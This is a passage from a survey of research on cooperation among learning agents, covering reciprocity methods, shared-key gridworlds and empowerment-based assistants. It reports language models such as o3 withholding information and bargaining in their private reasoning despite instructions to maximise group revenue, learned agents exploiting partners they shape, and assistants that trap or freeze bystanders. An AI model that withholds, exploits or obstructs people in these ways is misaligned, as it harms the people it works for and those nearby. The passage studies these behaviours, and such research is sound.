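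Q(own action, partner's action) + α × Q(partner's predicted action, own action).

The second term swaps the two actions, giving the return the agent would receive if it had made the partner's move and the partner had made the agent's. To get a defecting policy, the agent subtracts this term instead of adding it, so it acts to lower the partner's return.

In Morri and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, if the agent expects its partner to cooperate, cooperating is worth 3 + 3α and defecting is worth 4 + 0α, so the agent cooperates if α is more than one third. If it expects its partner to defect, cooperating is worth 0 + 4α and defecting is worth 1 + α, which gives the same threshold. The weight α works like the weight w on another agent's reward in the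 donation game, except that here the other agent's reward is the agent's own estimate.

An agent that always used the cooperative policy was easy to exploit. Against a selfish learner trained with PPO, a common policy-gradient method, it earned 0.7 per round while its partner earned 3.7. Morri and colleagues therefore added a switching rule. The agent compares its partner's actions with those its own cooperative policy would have chosen, and keeps a running total of how much worse off they leave it. When the total passes a threshold, the agent defects for a fixed number of steps and then cooperates again. Unlike Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent, which tracks its partner's gains, this one tracks its own losses, so it doesn't need to see its partner's rewards.

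The researchers tested the switching agent against PPO learners in three repeated games. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each agent names a number from 2 to 10. Both receive the lower number, with a bonus of 2 for the agent that named it and a penalty of 2 for the other, so each is tempted to undercut. The pairs' combined rewards, when the switching agent learned at the same time as its partner, were:

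| Game | Two PPO learners | Switching agent with PPO learner | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 5.99 | 6 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 7.98 | 8 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 14 | 16.8 | 20 |

In the first two games, a single reciprocating agent was enough to bring a selfish learner to almost perfect cooperation. When two agents both used the cooperative policy, they reached the best outcome in all three games, even when the players had unequal payoffs. But those payoffs still put the outcomes in roughly the same order for both players. If two agents wanted quite different things, an agent that judged its partner's interests by its own could help in ways the partner did not value.

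The fourth test was CleanUp-Lite, a two-player version of Clean Up on a four-by-five grid, where the advantage mostly disappeared. Two PPO learners earned a combined 14. A PPO learner earned 16 with the switching agent and 18 with the purely cooperative one, but the results varied so much between runs that these differences may be due to chance. The switching agent also tried to zap its partner about 60,000 times during training, compared with about 11,000 attempts by two cooperative agents. Punishing a partner this way puts it out of play for five rounds, when it might otherwise have cleaned the river.

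The formula may be part of the problem, because it exchanges the agents' actions but not their positions. This makes sense in a matrix game, which has no positions. But in a gridworld, "step left" can mean picking an apple for one agent and walking into a wall for the other. Morri and colleagues call their cooperative value a "crude approximation" of the pair's joint return, and it is cruder in a gridworld than in a matrix game. They did not test the Coin Game.

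### What an agent must know, and about how many others

The methods differ a good deal in what they require:

| Method | Information about the other agent | Largest group tested |
|---|---|---|
| Switching (Lerer and Peysakhovich) | Its rewards, and a simulator of the game | 2 |
| LOLA | Its rewards, and its parameters or a model fitted to its actions | 2 |
| Advantage Alignment | Its rewards during training | 7 |
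| Co-player inference | Its actions | 2 |
| Reciprocal Q-augmentation | Its actions | 2 |

A designer who trains both agents can easily supply their rewards and parameters. The requirement becomes an obstacle when the agents belong to different owners, which is also when their goals are likely to conflict. Duque and colleagues faced a similar problem in a negotiation game where each agent's valuation of the items is normally private. They made the valuations public because their method would otherwise have had an unfair advantage over ordinary learners.

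Even the less demanding methods need good information about the partner's behavior. Morri and colleagues' agent learns from both agents' actions, and the formula for training its policy averages over the partner's action probabilities. An agent without access to the partner's policy would have to estimate those probabilities, and the estimate could be poor in a game where agents see only part of the grid.

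The restriction to two players is harder to remove. In a two-player game, an agent knows who defected against it, and its response affects only that agent. In a group of five sharing a river, an agent that stops cleaning to punish a free-rider also punishes the three that were cleaning. Morri and colleagues chose two-player games for this reason.

Duque and colleagues extended Advantage Alignment to larger groups by adding up the advantages of all the other agents. The correction then depends on their total and does not single out a free-rider. They tested it in a version of Harvest where five trained agents shared the apples with two greedy ones. Their best agent out of ten runs scored 1.63 on a normalised scale, and the best alternative method scored 0.94.

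How the agents achieved this depended on the weight β. At 0.5, most agents ate apples as fast as they could. At 2, they took turns around the bushes and left some apples to regrow, which was best for the group but let greedy agents exploit them. The most successful agents in this larger group had a weight of 1. They ate with moderate restraint and protected their cooperation by obstructing others, each guarding a bush and zapping any agent that came near.

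### Shaping can also serve exploitation

An agent that can change what its partner learns may use this ability to gain more than its partner. In Foerster and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, a LOLA agent paired with an ordinary learner averaged −1.28 per round and its partner averaged −1.54, both better than under mutual defection. The LOLA agent did worse by exploiting an ordinary learner than it did with another LOLA agent, where it averaged −1.04.

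Lee and colleagues found a much more lopsided case. They used a second level of training to discover a shaping rule instead of designing one. A separate network learned how to update an agent's policy after each match to maximise the agent's return over all its matches. Its only inputs were the agent's own rewards and both players' moves. By the end of 50 matches of the Prisoner's Dilemma, an ordinary learner facing this agent cooperated in 92.9% of rounds, while the agent cooperated in only 16.4%.

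The agent kept the ordinary learner cooperating by changing its own policy from match to match. In replayed matches where the agent used its final policy throughout, the learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so it had not simply failed to notice that it was losing. Yet two agents using the same discovered rule cooperated with each other in 99.8% of the final rounds.

The training partners probably explain much of this difference. Lee and colleagues gave equal weight to play against copies and play against ordinary learners, so the rule had to do well with both. Two earlier shaping methods in their tournament, M-FOS and SHAPER, had trained only against ordinary learners. In Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve, agents trained by these methods refused to swerve. Refusing works against a partner that learns to give way, but two such agents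 crash, and these methods scored lowest when they played against copies of themselves.

In the Coin Game, the discovered rule barely shaped its partner. Lee and colleagues had to use a more limited form of the rule there, which could only scale an ordinary learning step up or down. Training left the scaling factor at almost exactly 1, so the agent learned like an ordinary selfish learner and came third of five.

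## The shared key, where helping is free but nobody sees it

In the worlds described so far, an agent that helps usually gives something up, such as apples it could have picked or a coin it could have taken. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025) introduces a gridworld where an agent gives up almost nothing by helping, and both agents benefit. Two agents share one key, and an agent helps by putting the key down after using it. None of the learning algorithms Malenfant and Richards first tried learned to do this reliably, and all of them ended up less successful than agents that moved at random.

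A "hidden gift" is help that the recipient cannot tell it has received, as when a neighbour leaves a parking space free before you come home. Malenfant and Richards call their world the Manitokan task, after effigies where Plains Indigenous people in North America left goods for others to use. Barkwell's *Manitokanac* (2015) describes the Cree, the Ojibway and their Métis kin exchanging gifts at these effigies.

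### One key and two doors

The world is a four-by-four grid. Each episode starts with the agents, the key and two locked doors in random places. Each agent can open only one of the doors, although the two look the same. An agent can step forward, turn left or right, pick up the key, drop it, or open its door. It sees only the three-by-three block of squares around it. The episode ends when both doors are open, or after 150 steps.

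A successful episode goes like this:

1. One agent finds the key, carries it to its own door and opens it, for a reward of 0.5.
2. It drops the key.
3. The other agent finds the key and opens its own door, also for 0.5.
4. Both agents immediately receive a joint reward of 1.

Each agent therefore earns 1.5 in total. A dropped key looks the same as an untouched one, so an agent that finds a key cannot tell whether its partner has already used it. The agent cannot return the favour, but it doesn't need to, because opening its own door is already in its interest.

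Once an agent has opened its door, keeping the key earns it no further reward, while dropping the key takes one step and may lead to the joint reward. In the joint job described earlier, the partner's chance of contributing had to exceed c/b. Here c is practically zero, so any chance is enough. With the discount factor of 0.99 that most of the agents used, a joint reward 40 steps away is worth about 0.67. Even if the partner has only a 10% chance of finishing the job, dropping the key has an expected value of about 0.067, compared with zero for keeping it.

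The agents' goals do not conflict here either. If nobody ever dropped the key, the agents would compete for it, because only the first to reach it could open a door. But when both are willing to drop it, both get the full 1.5, and the only advantage of reaching it first is getting the 0.5 sooner. A purely selfish agent that calculated its return correctly would drop the key.

### Less successful than random agents

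Malenfant and Richards tested nine algorithms, including several designed for teams:

- Plain policy gradients, where each agent adjusts its own policy with the help of a critic, a second network that estimates returns.
- IPPO and MAPPO, two forms of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which limits how much one update can change a policy. IPPO agents learn separately, while MAPPO agents share a critic.
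- COMA, which compares an agent's action with the other actions it could have taken, to estimate what that action added to the team's reward.
- VDN, QMIX and QTRAN, which learn a value estimate for each agent and combine these into one for the team.
- MAVEN, which is designed to explore more thoroughly.
- SAF, which lets agents exchange learned signals and choose among several policies.

All the agents had recurrent networks. The researchers trained each algorithm ten times with different random seeds. Each run used 32 parallel copies of the world, with 10,000 episodes in each.

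Random agents opened both doors in only a few per cent of episodes, and every trained pair ended below that level. MAPPO, IPPO and SAF agents learned to open their own doors, so they earned more reward than random agents. But the MAPPO and SAF agents almost stopped dropping the key, while in IPPO pairs one agent dropped it more often as the other dropped it less. COMA, VDN, QMIX and QTRAN agents failed even to collect their individual rewards. VDN, QMIX, QTRAN and MAVEN agents sometimes dropped the key early in training but later either held on to it or avoided it, while random agents had the advantage of continuing to drop it.

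VDN, QMIX and QTRAN may have failed mainly because rewards are rare, rather than because the gift is hidden. All three rely on Q-learning, and in a version with one agent, one key and one door, a deep Q-network never settled above 50% success, even after an extensive search over its settings. PPO and plain policy gradients did better in that version. The failure of the PPO agents in the shared task is more informative, because they learned to open their own doors and still did not pass on the key.

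### Why a free gift is hard to learn

The problem is credit assignment. The joint reward arrives only after the partner has found the key, carried it to the right door and opened it. Early in training, the partner seldom manages this, so most drops earn no joint reward. An agent that drops the key too soon can also lose its own reward.

Suppose that dropping the key before reaching its door cuts an agent's chance of opening that door from 80% to 40%, which lowers its expected reward by 0.2. Dropping the key after the door is open earns the agent 1 with probability p, the chance that its partner finishes the job. If early and late drops are equally common and the learner cannot tell them apart, dropping seems worthwhile only when p is above 0.2 (ignoring discounting), even though a late drop loses nothing.

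Malenfant and Richards thought agents might be confusing early and late drops because they lacked a clear signal of whether they had opened their door or were holding the key. They added both facts to the agents' observations and retested four of the algorithms: COMA, MAPPO, QMIX and plain policy gradients. All four still did worse than random, so knowing when a drop is safe was evidently not enough.

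They then told each agent which action it had just taken. Until then, an agent had no direct record of having dropped the key. Now its recurrent network could retain that information until the joint reward arrived. The plain policy-gradient agents succeeded far more often than random ones, but still far from always. COMA, MAPPO and QMIX agents did not improve.

The plain policy-gradient agents had lacked the information they needed to learn the value of dropping the key. They cannot have been keeping it for a higher reward, because the rewards were exactly the same as before.

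A longer record of actions did not reliably help. Agents given their last two or four actions did worse than those given only one, while agents given eight or sixteen did about as well as those given one. Malenfant and Richards do not explain the dip. When they shuffled the eight actions, success fell almost to zero. An agent with a shuffled record may know that it has opened a door and dropped a key, but not which it did first.

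It is also unclear why PPO failed where plain policy gradients succeeded. Malenfant and Richards suggest that PPO's limit on policy changes may introduce a bias that needs correcting, and they note that PPO can struggle when rewards change over time. But their PPO agents also had different networks, a different optimiser and a learning rate one fifth as high. Any of these differences could have contributed to the failure, so the comparison does not show that the limit was responsible.

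### Correcting for a partner that is still learning

Even the successful agents' success rates rose and fell sharply during training. Malenfant and Richards attribute this to the joint reward, which depends on the partner. If the partner uses a dropped key 5% of the time early on and 50% later, dropping the key becomes ten times as valuable. If the partner then starts avoiding the key, the value falls again. In *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, Malenfant (2026) describes this as a continual-learning problem, which an agent can face even after its own learning has stopped.

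To deal with this, Malenfant and Richards split an agent's expected return into an individual part, from its own door, and a collective part, from the joint reward. They then add a correction to the ordinary policy-gradient update. With one adjustable number for each agent, x and y, and J for the collective part, the correction has the form

(∂²J/∂x∂y) / E[log π].

The numerator measures how a change in one agent's policy alters the effect of the other's policy on the collective return. In the denominator, π is the probability of the action taken at the final step, and E denotes an average. Dividing by the logarithm of π makes the correction larger when the final action is more predictable. If that action's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the logarithm goes from about −0.69 to −0.11, and the correction becomes between six and seven times as large.

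The derivation treats E[log π] as the policy's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its actions are, but entropy has the opposite sign. The experiments therefore support the correction better than the algebra does.

The full correction requires access to the partner's policy, but in a second version, called self-correction, each agent uses only its own policy and parameters. Malenfant and Richards justify this by noting that the agents share the joint reward and that the same policy is best for both. The algorithm treats any reward of at least 1 as collective, calculates an extra update from those rewards alone and divides it by the log-probability of the agent's final action. The designer must therefore know how to separate joint rewards from individual ones.

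The researchers compared both versions of the correction with plain policy gradients and with agents that received a bonus for keeping their actions varied. All four kinds of agent had access to their last action and trained for up to 26,000 episodes. All eventually reached fairly high success rates, so agents could learn to pass on the key without the correction. The correction mainly made their success rates more stable. The plain agents' success rate fluctuated widely, and the bonus for variety helped only at the very beginning. The full correction reduced the fluctuations somewhat, and self-correction reduced them most. The researchers suspect that the full correction adds noise because it uses two policies.

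They also report a correlation of 0.996 between the size of the self-correction term and the success rate. This is weak evidence that the term causes success, because the algorithm calculates the term from the joint reward, and the term is zero when there is no joint reward.

Reversing the sign of the term was a better test. The agents then competed for the key and avoided dropping it. Joint success fell and individual rewards rose. The term can therefore influence whether agents cooperate as well as how steadily they learn.

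The researchers expected LOLA, which accounts for the partner's next learning step, to have an advantage because it uses the partner's actual policy. By the end of training, the two versions they tuned had typical success rates close to those of self-correction, but they fluctuated more, and their median success across all of training was below that of plain policy gradients. Self-correction had information about which rewards were joint, which LOLA lacked and does not need.

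Self-correction still made success steadier when only one agent used it, but success came later and was lower than when both did.

### Changing the rewards and the turn order

If agents keep the key because they cannot connect a drop with its reward, paying them directly for dropping it should help. Malenfant and Richards tested this and several other changes on plain policy-gradient agents that knew their last action:

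| Change to the rewards | Effect |
|---|---|
| Add 1 for the first drop after opening one's own door | Joint success rose faster |
| Subtract 0.5 or 1 for each step holding the key after opening one's own door (the paper gives both figures) | Agents avoided the key |
| Add smaller random rewards that fade during training | Joint success fell severely |
| Remove the joint reward | Joint success disappeared |
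| Remove the individual rewards | Joint success fell sharply |

The first result supports the credit-assignment explanation, because a reward given at the moment of the drop no longer depends on what the partner does next. The agents still did not always succeed. An agent can drop the key at the right moment and get its bonus, but the pair fails if the partner does not find the key or the door.

The penalty for holding the key backfired because agents that had not yet learned to drop it promptly did better by never picking it up. The penalty was 0.5 per step, so an agent that held the key for two steps after opening its door lost 1, twice what the door was worth.

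The last two rows show why the individual reward is useful even though it does nothing to encourage sharing. Agents with no joint reward raced for the key. When the joint reward was the only one, an agent received nothing until both had completed the whole sequence, so it had no early reward to help it learn what the key was for.

Success also depended heavily on turn order. In the main experiments, the same agent always moved first. When the researchers alternated the first mover between episodes, success fell sharply, and the agents' contributions swung back and forth, with one earning more as the other earned less. When they chose the first mover at random, success almost disappeared. They suggest that agents near the key could no longer predict which of them would reach it first.

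The successful agents had apparently come to rely on a fixed order rather than learned a general rule for sharing a key. Agents that could talk might agree on who goes first or promise to drop the key. SAF agents could exchange learned signals but could not make such explicit commitments.

The experiments also involved only two agents on a four-by-four grid. Malenfant and Richards expect larger groups to find the task harder, because the delay between a drop and the joint reward grows with the number of agents that still need the key. A larger grid might make the gift harder to detect too. In the small one, an agent's three-by-three view can cover more than half the squares, so it may sometimes see its partner drop the key.

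### Is an agent that keeps the key selfish?

An observer who saw only that trained agents stopped dropping the key might call them selfish. Nguyen, Malenfant and Richards (2025) use that word for a similar result in *Emergent Reciprocity Through Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained four PPO agents in a 30-by-30 world with a different type of berry in each quarter. At the end of the episode, each agent received a reward that rose steeply with the number of types it had collected. The agents could have left berries for one another at a central meeting point, but they mostly stayed in their own quarter, held on to their berries for longer and almost stopped dropping them.

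Those agents may have been selfish in that they pursued only their own reward, but their hoarding does not show that they gained from it. PPO agents in the Manitokan task also learned to keep what they picked up, and doing so lost them the joint reward. Nguyen and colleagues say that their agents settled on a poor policy and call for better credit assignment. We cannot tell from a falling drop rate alone whether an agent gains by keeping things or has not learned what giving them away would bring.

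With language models, failures to help can be more deliberate. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of a model tasks that each required four pieces of information, many of them held by other copies. Sending a piece neither lowered nor raised the sender's own payoff, and the sender kept the information, but the instructions told the models to maximise the group's total revenue.

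OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% as many tasks as a simple program that always asked, shared and submitted. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system answered every request for information, o3 reached 95%, so it could ask for information and complete tasks. When the system made all the requests and o3 only had to answer them, o3 reached 15%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, shared information but did the rest of the task poorly, reaching 26% when the system answered requests and 86% when the system made them.

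o3's written reasoning supports the diagnosis. About 39% of its private notes contained explicit talk of withholding or bargaining, even though the other agents could freely give anything it might bargain for. A small payment for each piece shared, worth a tenth of a task's value, nearly tripled o3's output.

The automated test results for o3-mini are harder to interpret. In ordinary play, the model answered 95% of requests and completed half the possible tasks, but with automatic requests its score fell to 17%. The large number of requests may have changed how it behaved, so the low score may reflect more than unwillingness to help.

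Self-interest is easier to identify when helping reduces the helper's own reward by an amount researchers can vary. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, let a model choose between taking a safe local reward of 0.35 and giving up k in reward to uncover a hazard in another agent's task. The other agents followed fixed scripts, so the team always succeeded if the model uncovered the hazard and always failed if it took the local reward. A model that receives a share α of the team reward earns more by helping only when α is above 0.35 + k. When k is 0.10, the model needs a share of more than 45%.

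GPT-5.6 Sol followed this threshold closely. It never helped when its share was 0.05 below the threshold, helped 69% of the time at the threshold, and always helped when its share was 0.05 above it. If a model starts helping at the point where helping begins to raise its own payoff, that is good evidence that it is acting on that payoff. The Manitokan task has no such point, because keeping the key never raises an agent's payoff once the door is open.

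Other models helped even when doing so lowered their own payoff. Claude Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of these decisions and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46.3%, although both correctly identified the option with the higher payoff every time. Some of their written explanations mentioned the loss and gave protecting the other agent from an unsafe choice as the priority.

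## Agents trained only to help, and the bystanders they obstruct

The agents described so far mostly had goals of their own, such as eating apples or opening a door. A designer can also train an agent only to help. Such a helper gives up no reward by helping, since it can't earn reward any other way, but it still needs to know what would help. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained helpers that did not know the other agent's goal and instead tried to give it as many options as possible. This worked well with one agent to help, but when other researchers added a bystander, helpers of this kind often got in its way.

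### Three measures of choice

Franzmeyer and colleagues call the agent with a goal the leader. Whatever the leader wants, it is more likely to get it if it can reach many different states, so the helper's reward is a measure of the leader's choice. They define three such measures:

- Discrete choice is the number of different states the leader could be in after n steps, where n is called the horizon.
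- Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps, −Σ P(s) log P(s), where P(s) is the probability that the leader ends up in state s.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action, −Σ π(a) log π(a), where π(a) is the probability that the leader takes action a.

Discrete choice is the easiest to work out by hand. Imagine two rooms of three by three squares, with a single door square between them. The leader stands in the middle of the left-hand room and can move one square in any of four directions or stay put. The number of squares it could occupy at the end of the horizon is:

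| Horizon | Door shut | Door open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 5 | 5 |
| 2 steps | 9 | 10 |
| 3 steps | 9 | 11 |
| 4 steps | 9 | 14 |
| 5 steps | 9 | 17 |
| 6 steps | 9 | 19 |

A helper with a horizon of six steps more than doubles its reward by opening the door. With a horizon of one step, it gains nothing until the leader happens to stand next to the door.

Discrete choice gives a state the leader almost never visits the same weight as one it visits constantly. Entropic choice corrects for this by measuring the entropy of the states the leader could end up in. If the leader could end up in any of four states with equal probability, the entropy is 2 bits. If it ends up in one of them 70% of the time and in each of the others 10% of the time, the entropy is 1.36 bits, the same as for about 2.6 equally likely states.

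To calculate either measure, the helper has to estimate how the leader moves from state to state, which becomes difficult in a large world. Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action only. A closely pursued leader may have only one sensible move, which puts the entropy near zero, while a leader in no danger can move in several directions and has a higher entropy. Immediate choice is also low when the leader is about to take the last step to its goal, so a low value can mean either that the leader is cornered or that it is pursuing a clear goal.

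### Opening doors and staying out of the way

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested their helpers in four situations. In one gridworld, only the helper could open a door that the leader needed to go through. In another, the helper had to keep out of a narrow hallway so the leader could get through. The third was a foraging game in which the leader needed the helper's cooperation to collect food. The fourth was a game of tag in which other agents chased the leader and the helper could protect it.

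The researchers also trained helpers on the leader's true reward, which shows how much is lost by not knowing the goal. Helpers that only tried to give the leader more choice often did about as well as those trained on the true reward, and in some cases did better.

Credit assignment is one likely reason a helper could do better without knowing the goal. A helper that shares the leader's reward learns nothing until the leader succeeds, which may take many steps and depends on what the leader does. A helper rewarded for giving the leader more choice gets more reward as soon as the door opens. Shared-key agents had a similar advantage when they got a bonus as soon as they dropped the key.

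Some combinations of the horizon and the helper's discount factor produced bad helpers, which left the door shut or blocked the hallway. As the table above shows, a short horizon can make opening a door look worthless. A low discount factor can have the same effect if the helper has to reduce the leader's choice for a while before increasing it. Suppose the helper gets in the leader's way while going to the door, so that the leader has one fewer reachable square for five steps, and the open door then adds two squares permanently. Going to the door improves the helper's own measure of success only if 3γ⁵ is greater than 1, so the discount factor γ must be above about 0.8.

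Even with good settings, an assistant can give people more choice without helping them get what they want. For example, one meant to help a pilot land a spacecraft might keep it in the air, because a craft on the ground has fewer places to go.

### Caring about others while doing a job

Most agents that could help also have work to do. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, gave an agent its own task and added a number, the caring coefficient, that sets how much it values the effect on others. In the simplest version, the agent completes its task and leaves, and then a second agent enters the world as the first one left it. The first agent's total reward is

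own reward + α × V(final state),

where α is the caring coefficient and V is the return the second agent can expect from that starting point. The researchers trained the second agent beforehand, so its values were available to the first.

Their main test was Craft-World, a gridworld loosely based on the video game *Minecraft*. Each agent has to collect wood, a hammer and a key, make a box in a locked factory, and leave. It loses 1 point for every step. There is only one key, so if an agent leaves with it, the next agent can't complete the task.

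The researchers retrained the first agent 700 times, raising α from 0 to 7 in small steps. At 0, the agent left with the key. With α just above 0, it put the key back on its way out, at little or no loss to itself. As α rose further, it began to make larger sacrifices. It carried extra wood and a hammer to the factory for the next agent, although it lost 12 points by leaving the wood there, and returned the key to the spot nearest the entrance.

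Some of this help was wasteful, because the second agent could have done the same work and lost no more points than the first. For example, if the extra wood saves the second agent six steps, an agent with α above 2 will give up 12 points to save the second agent 6. The two agents' combined reward was highest at a middle value of α. In Clean Up, the teams with fully shared rewards had the same problem, with too many agents cleaning the river.

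A version with both agents in the world at once shows exactly where the behaviour changes. The second agent followed a fixed set of rules, and failing to make its box cost it 100 points. The rewards were:

| Caring coefficient α | What the caring agent does | Caring agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| From 0.011 to 1 | Uses the key first, then returns it | −25 | −33 | −58 |
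| Above 1 | Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

These are the thresholds we would expect from the donation game, where an agent helps once its weight on the other's reward exceeds c/b, its own loss divided by the other's gain. The caring agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the other 90, so the threshold is 1/90, or about 0.011. It loses 8 points by letting the other go first and saves the other 8, so the threshold is 1. Above that level, the agent takes on a delay that the other would have had, and the total stays the same.

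An agent's help also depends on how many others might benefit. In another experiment, an agent had to choose where to leave a key that any of five future users might need. With α at 1, it chose the most convenient room, which only two of them could enter. With α at 5, it chose a room open to four, and with α at 25, it walked to a distant common area that all five could use.

A fixed coefficient makes an agent equally considerate towards someone in trouble and someone who is about to harm it. Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022), in *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, let the weight change with the situation. Their agent learns from

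β × own reward + (1 − β) × other agent's reward, with β = 1/(1 + e^(−kρ)).

Here ρ runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much better off an action leaves the other agent than the agent taking it, and the designer chooses k. If k is 5 and ρ is 0.5, meaning the other agent comes out well ahead, the agent puts 92% of the weight on its own reward. If ρ is −0.5, meaning the other agent comes out equally far behind, it puts only 8% on its own reward. The guilt term in Clean Up similarly made agents more generous when they were ahead.

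Senadeera and colleagues' agent infers the other agent's rewards from its behaviour. Comparing the two agents' prospects still requires a common scale, so the researchers rescale the inferred rewards to match their own agent's. This makes an assumption about how much each outcome matters to the other agent, which behaviour alone can't confirm.

Whom an agent should care about remains an open question. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues give an example with three agents that all want to reach an exit, each losing 1 point per step. The shortest route crosses a garden belonging to agent 2, who loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through it. Agent 1 values agent 3's reward as highly as its own. If agent 1 gives agent 2's reward no weight, it walks through the garden, and if it gives it a weight of 1, it goes around. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, because preventing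 each trespass is now worth 200 points to it. The fence protects the garden but forces agent 3 to take the longer route, so agent 1 obstructs one agent it cares about by helping another.

### A helper with somebody else in the room

Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, studied what happens when the assistant gives no weight to the third party. Their 2026 revision is titled *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. In Disempower-Grid, their set of gridworlds, an assistant learns to help one simulated person, the user, while a second, the bystander, pursues its own goals. A robot that assists a nurse, for example, also shares the ward with patients and other staff.

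The user and the bystander each get a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, and in some worlds they must touch a key first. Their goal squares may be the same or different, and both can stand on a shared one at once. Their goals are therefore independent in the sense used earlier, because either can succeed without the other failing. Both follow A*, a standard path-planning program that finds a short route. Only the assistant learns, using PPO, and it is not given either one's goal.

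The worlds contain walls, movable boxes and narrow hallways. People can't walk through boxes or each other, and only the assistant can move the boxes. In the main examples, the user starts trapped in a corner by boxes, so the assistant has an obvious way to help.

### Effective empowerment

The assistant's main objective is to increase the user's empowerment, a measure of how much the user's own actions determine the states it will reach. Empowerment in its standard form is the highest value this measure can take under any way of choosing actions. Effective empowerment is the value under the policy the agent is actually following:

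E(s) = Σ P(a) Σ P(s′ | a) log [P(s′ | a) / P(s′)].

The outer sum runs over the user's possible actions a, and the inner sum runs over the states s′ it might later be in. P(s′ | a) is the probability of ending up in s′ after taking action a from the current state s, and P(s′) is that probability averaged over all the actions. If every action leads to the same mixture of outcomes, the two probabilities are equal, so the logarithm and empowerment are both zero. This quantity is known as mutual information. With logarithms to base 2, it is the number of bits an observer learns about the user's action by seeing where the user ended up.

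Suppose the user can try to move in four directions, each with probability ¼, and we look one step ahead:

| Position of the user | What its four moves do | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | All four lead to different squares | 2 bits |
| Hallway | Two succeed, two hit a wall | 1.5 bits |
| Hallway with a box at one end | One succeeds, three fail | 0.81 bits |
| Boxed in | All four fail | 0 bits |

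In this example, entropic choice would equal empowerment, because each action has one certain result. The two measures differ when something other than the user's actions affects the outcome. If a moving walkway carried the user to one of four squares at random, regardless of the user's action, the user would have 2 bits of entropic choice but zero empowerment.

The user's policy is unknown to the assistant, so Yang and colleagues model the user as moving at random. For each possible first action, the assistant simulates many short futures in which everyone then moves at random, and records where the user ends up. This calculation doesn't require the user's goal, but the people in the experiment do not move at random, so the assistant may protect options that its user would never take.

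### How the assistant gets in the way

Yang and colleagues first trained assistants in four hand-designed worlds, each giving the assistant different abilities:

| What the assistant can do | What happened to the bystander |
|---|---|
| Walk about, push and pull boxes next to it | A box the assistant pushed shut the bystander in a hallway |
| Walk about and only push boxes | It lost about as much as before, though the user gained less |
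| Move any box from a distance, without having a body | It still lost empowerment and reward |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for four steps | The assistant froze it more and more often as training went on |

The researchers compared four objectives: effective empowerment, discrete choice, entropic choice and a simpler measure based on how widely the user's final positions vary. All four increased the user's influence and reduced the bystander's in all of these worlds, so the problem doesn't depend on one particular formula for choice.

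In the first world, the assistant pushed a box away from the user and into the hallway, trapping the bystander. According to Yang and colleagues, the user would have benefited just as much if the assistant had stepped aside and left the box alone. The assistant could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but it never did. Its reward did not depend on the bystander, so it had no incentive to prefer the harmless option, even when both options were equally good for the user.

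The freezing result is more surprising, because stopping the bystander opens no doors and moves no boxes. Freezing probably helps by making the user's movements more predictable. A bystander that wanders into the user's path can block a move that would otherwise have succeeded, so the user's actions determine less reliably where it ends up. A frozen bystander interferes less, unless it is standing in the way. The assistant learned to freeze the bystander to let the user move slightly more freely, and its reward did not account for the effect on the bystander.

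The freezing differs from an attack in Gathering, where the attacker gets the apples its rival would have eaten, because the assistant does not collect what the bystander loses.

### Disempowerment as a loss against a reference

To say that an assistant disempowers a bystander, one has to say what would have happened otherwise. Yang and colleagues compare the trained assistant with a reference assistant. If J is the bystander's effective empowerment added up over an episode, with the usual discounting, then disempowerment is

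D = J(with the reference assistant) − J(with the trained assistant).

The assistant disempowers the bystander if D is greater than zero. The reference they use is an assistant that picks its actions at random.

Disempowerment and obstruction usually occur together, but only obstruction necessarily lowers the other agent's return. If a box blocks off an area the bystander never meant to visit, the bystander's empowerment falls but its return does not. In the four worlds above, both fell, so the assistants were obstructing the bystander as well as disempowering it.

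The revised paper includes a theorem on when small conflicts, called local trade-offs, add up to disempowerment. An action is a local trade-off if, compared with another action available at the time, it raises the user's long-run empowerment by at least some amount and lowers the bystander's by at least δ. Shutting the hallway is a local trade-off if it gives the user more freedom than leaving it open.

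The proof is a piece of bookkeeping:

1. Count how many more local trade-offs the trained assistant makes in an average episode than the reference assistant does. Call this number η.
2. Each costs the bystander at least δ, so together they cost it at least η × δ.
3. The trained assistant also differs from the reference in other ways, and some of these may benefit the bystander. Let ε be the most they could give back.
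4. The bystander's total loss is then at least ηδ − ε. If ηδ is greater than ε, the assistant disempowers it.

Suppose a trained assistant shuts the hallway once in every episode and a random assistant shuts it once in a fifth of episodes, so η is 0.8. If the bystander loses at least 5 bits over the rest of the episode from each closure, the extra closures reduce its total by at least 4 bits on average. If the other differences in the trained assistant's behavior restore at most 1.5 bits, the bystander ends up at least 2.5 bits worse off than with the random assistant.

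The theorem is correct but doesn't predict much by itself. It assumes that the assistant chooses trade-offs more often than the reference does, which nobody knows until the assistant has been trained. The bound ε is also hard to establish without measuring the bystander's total empowerment, and at that point one could calculate D directly. The theorem does help identify which situations are dangerous. An assistant can make a local trade-off if it controls a hallway, for example, but not if it can only choose between helping both people and helping neither.

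### Between 27 and 96 per cent

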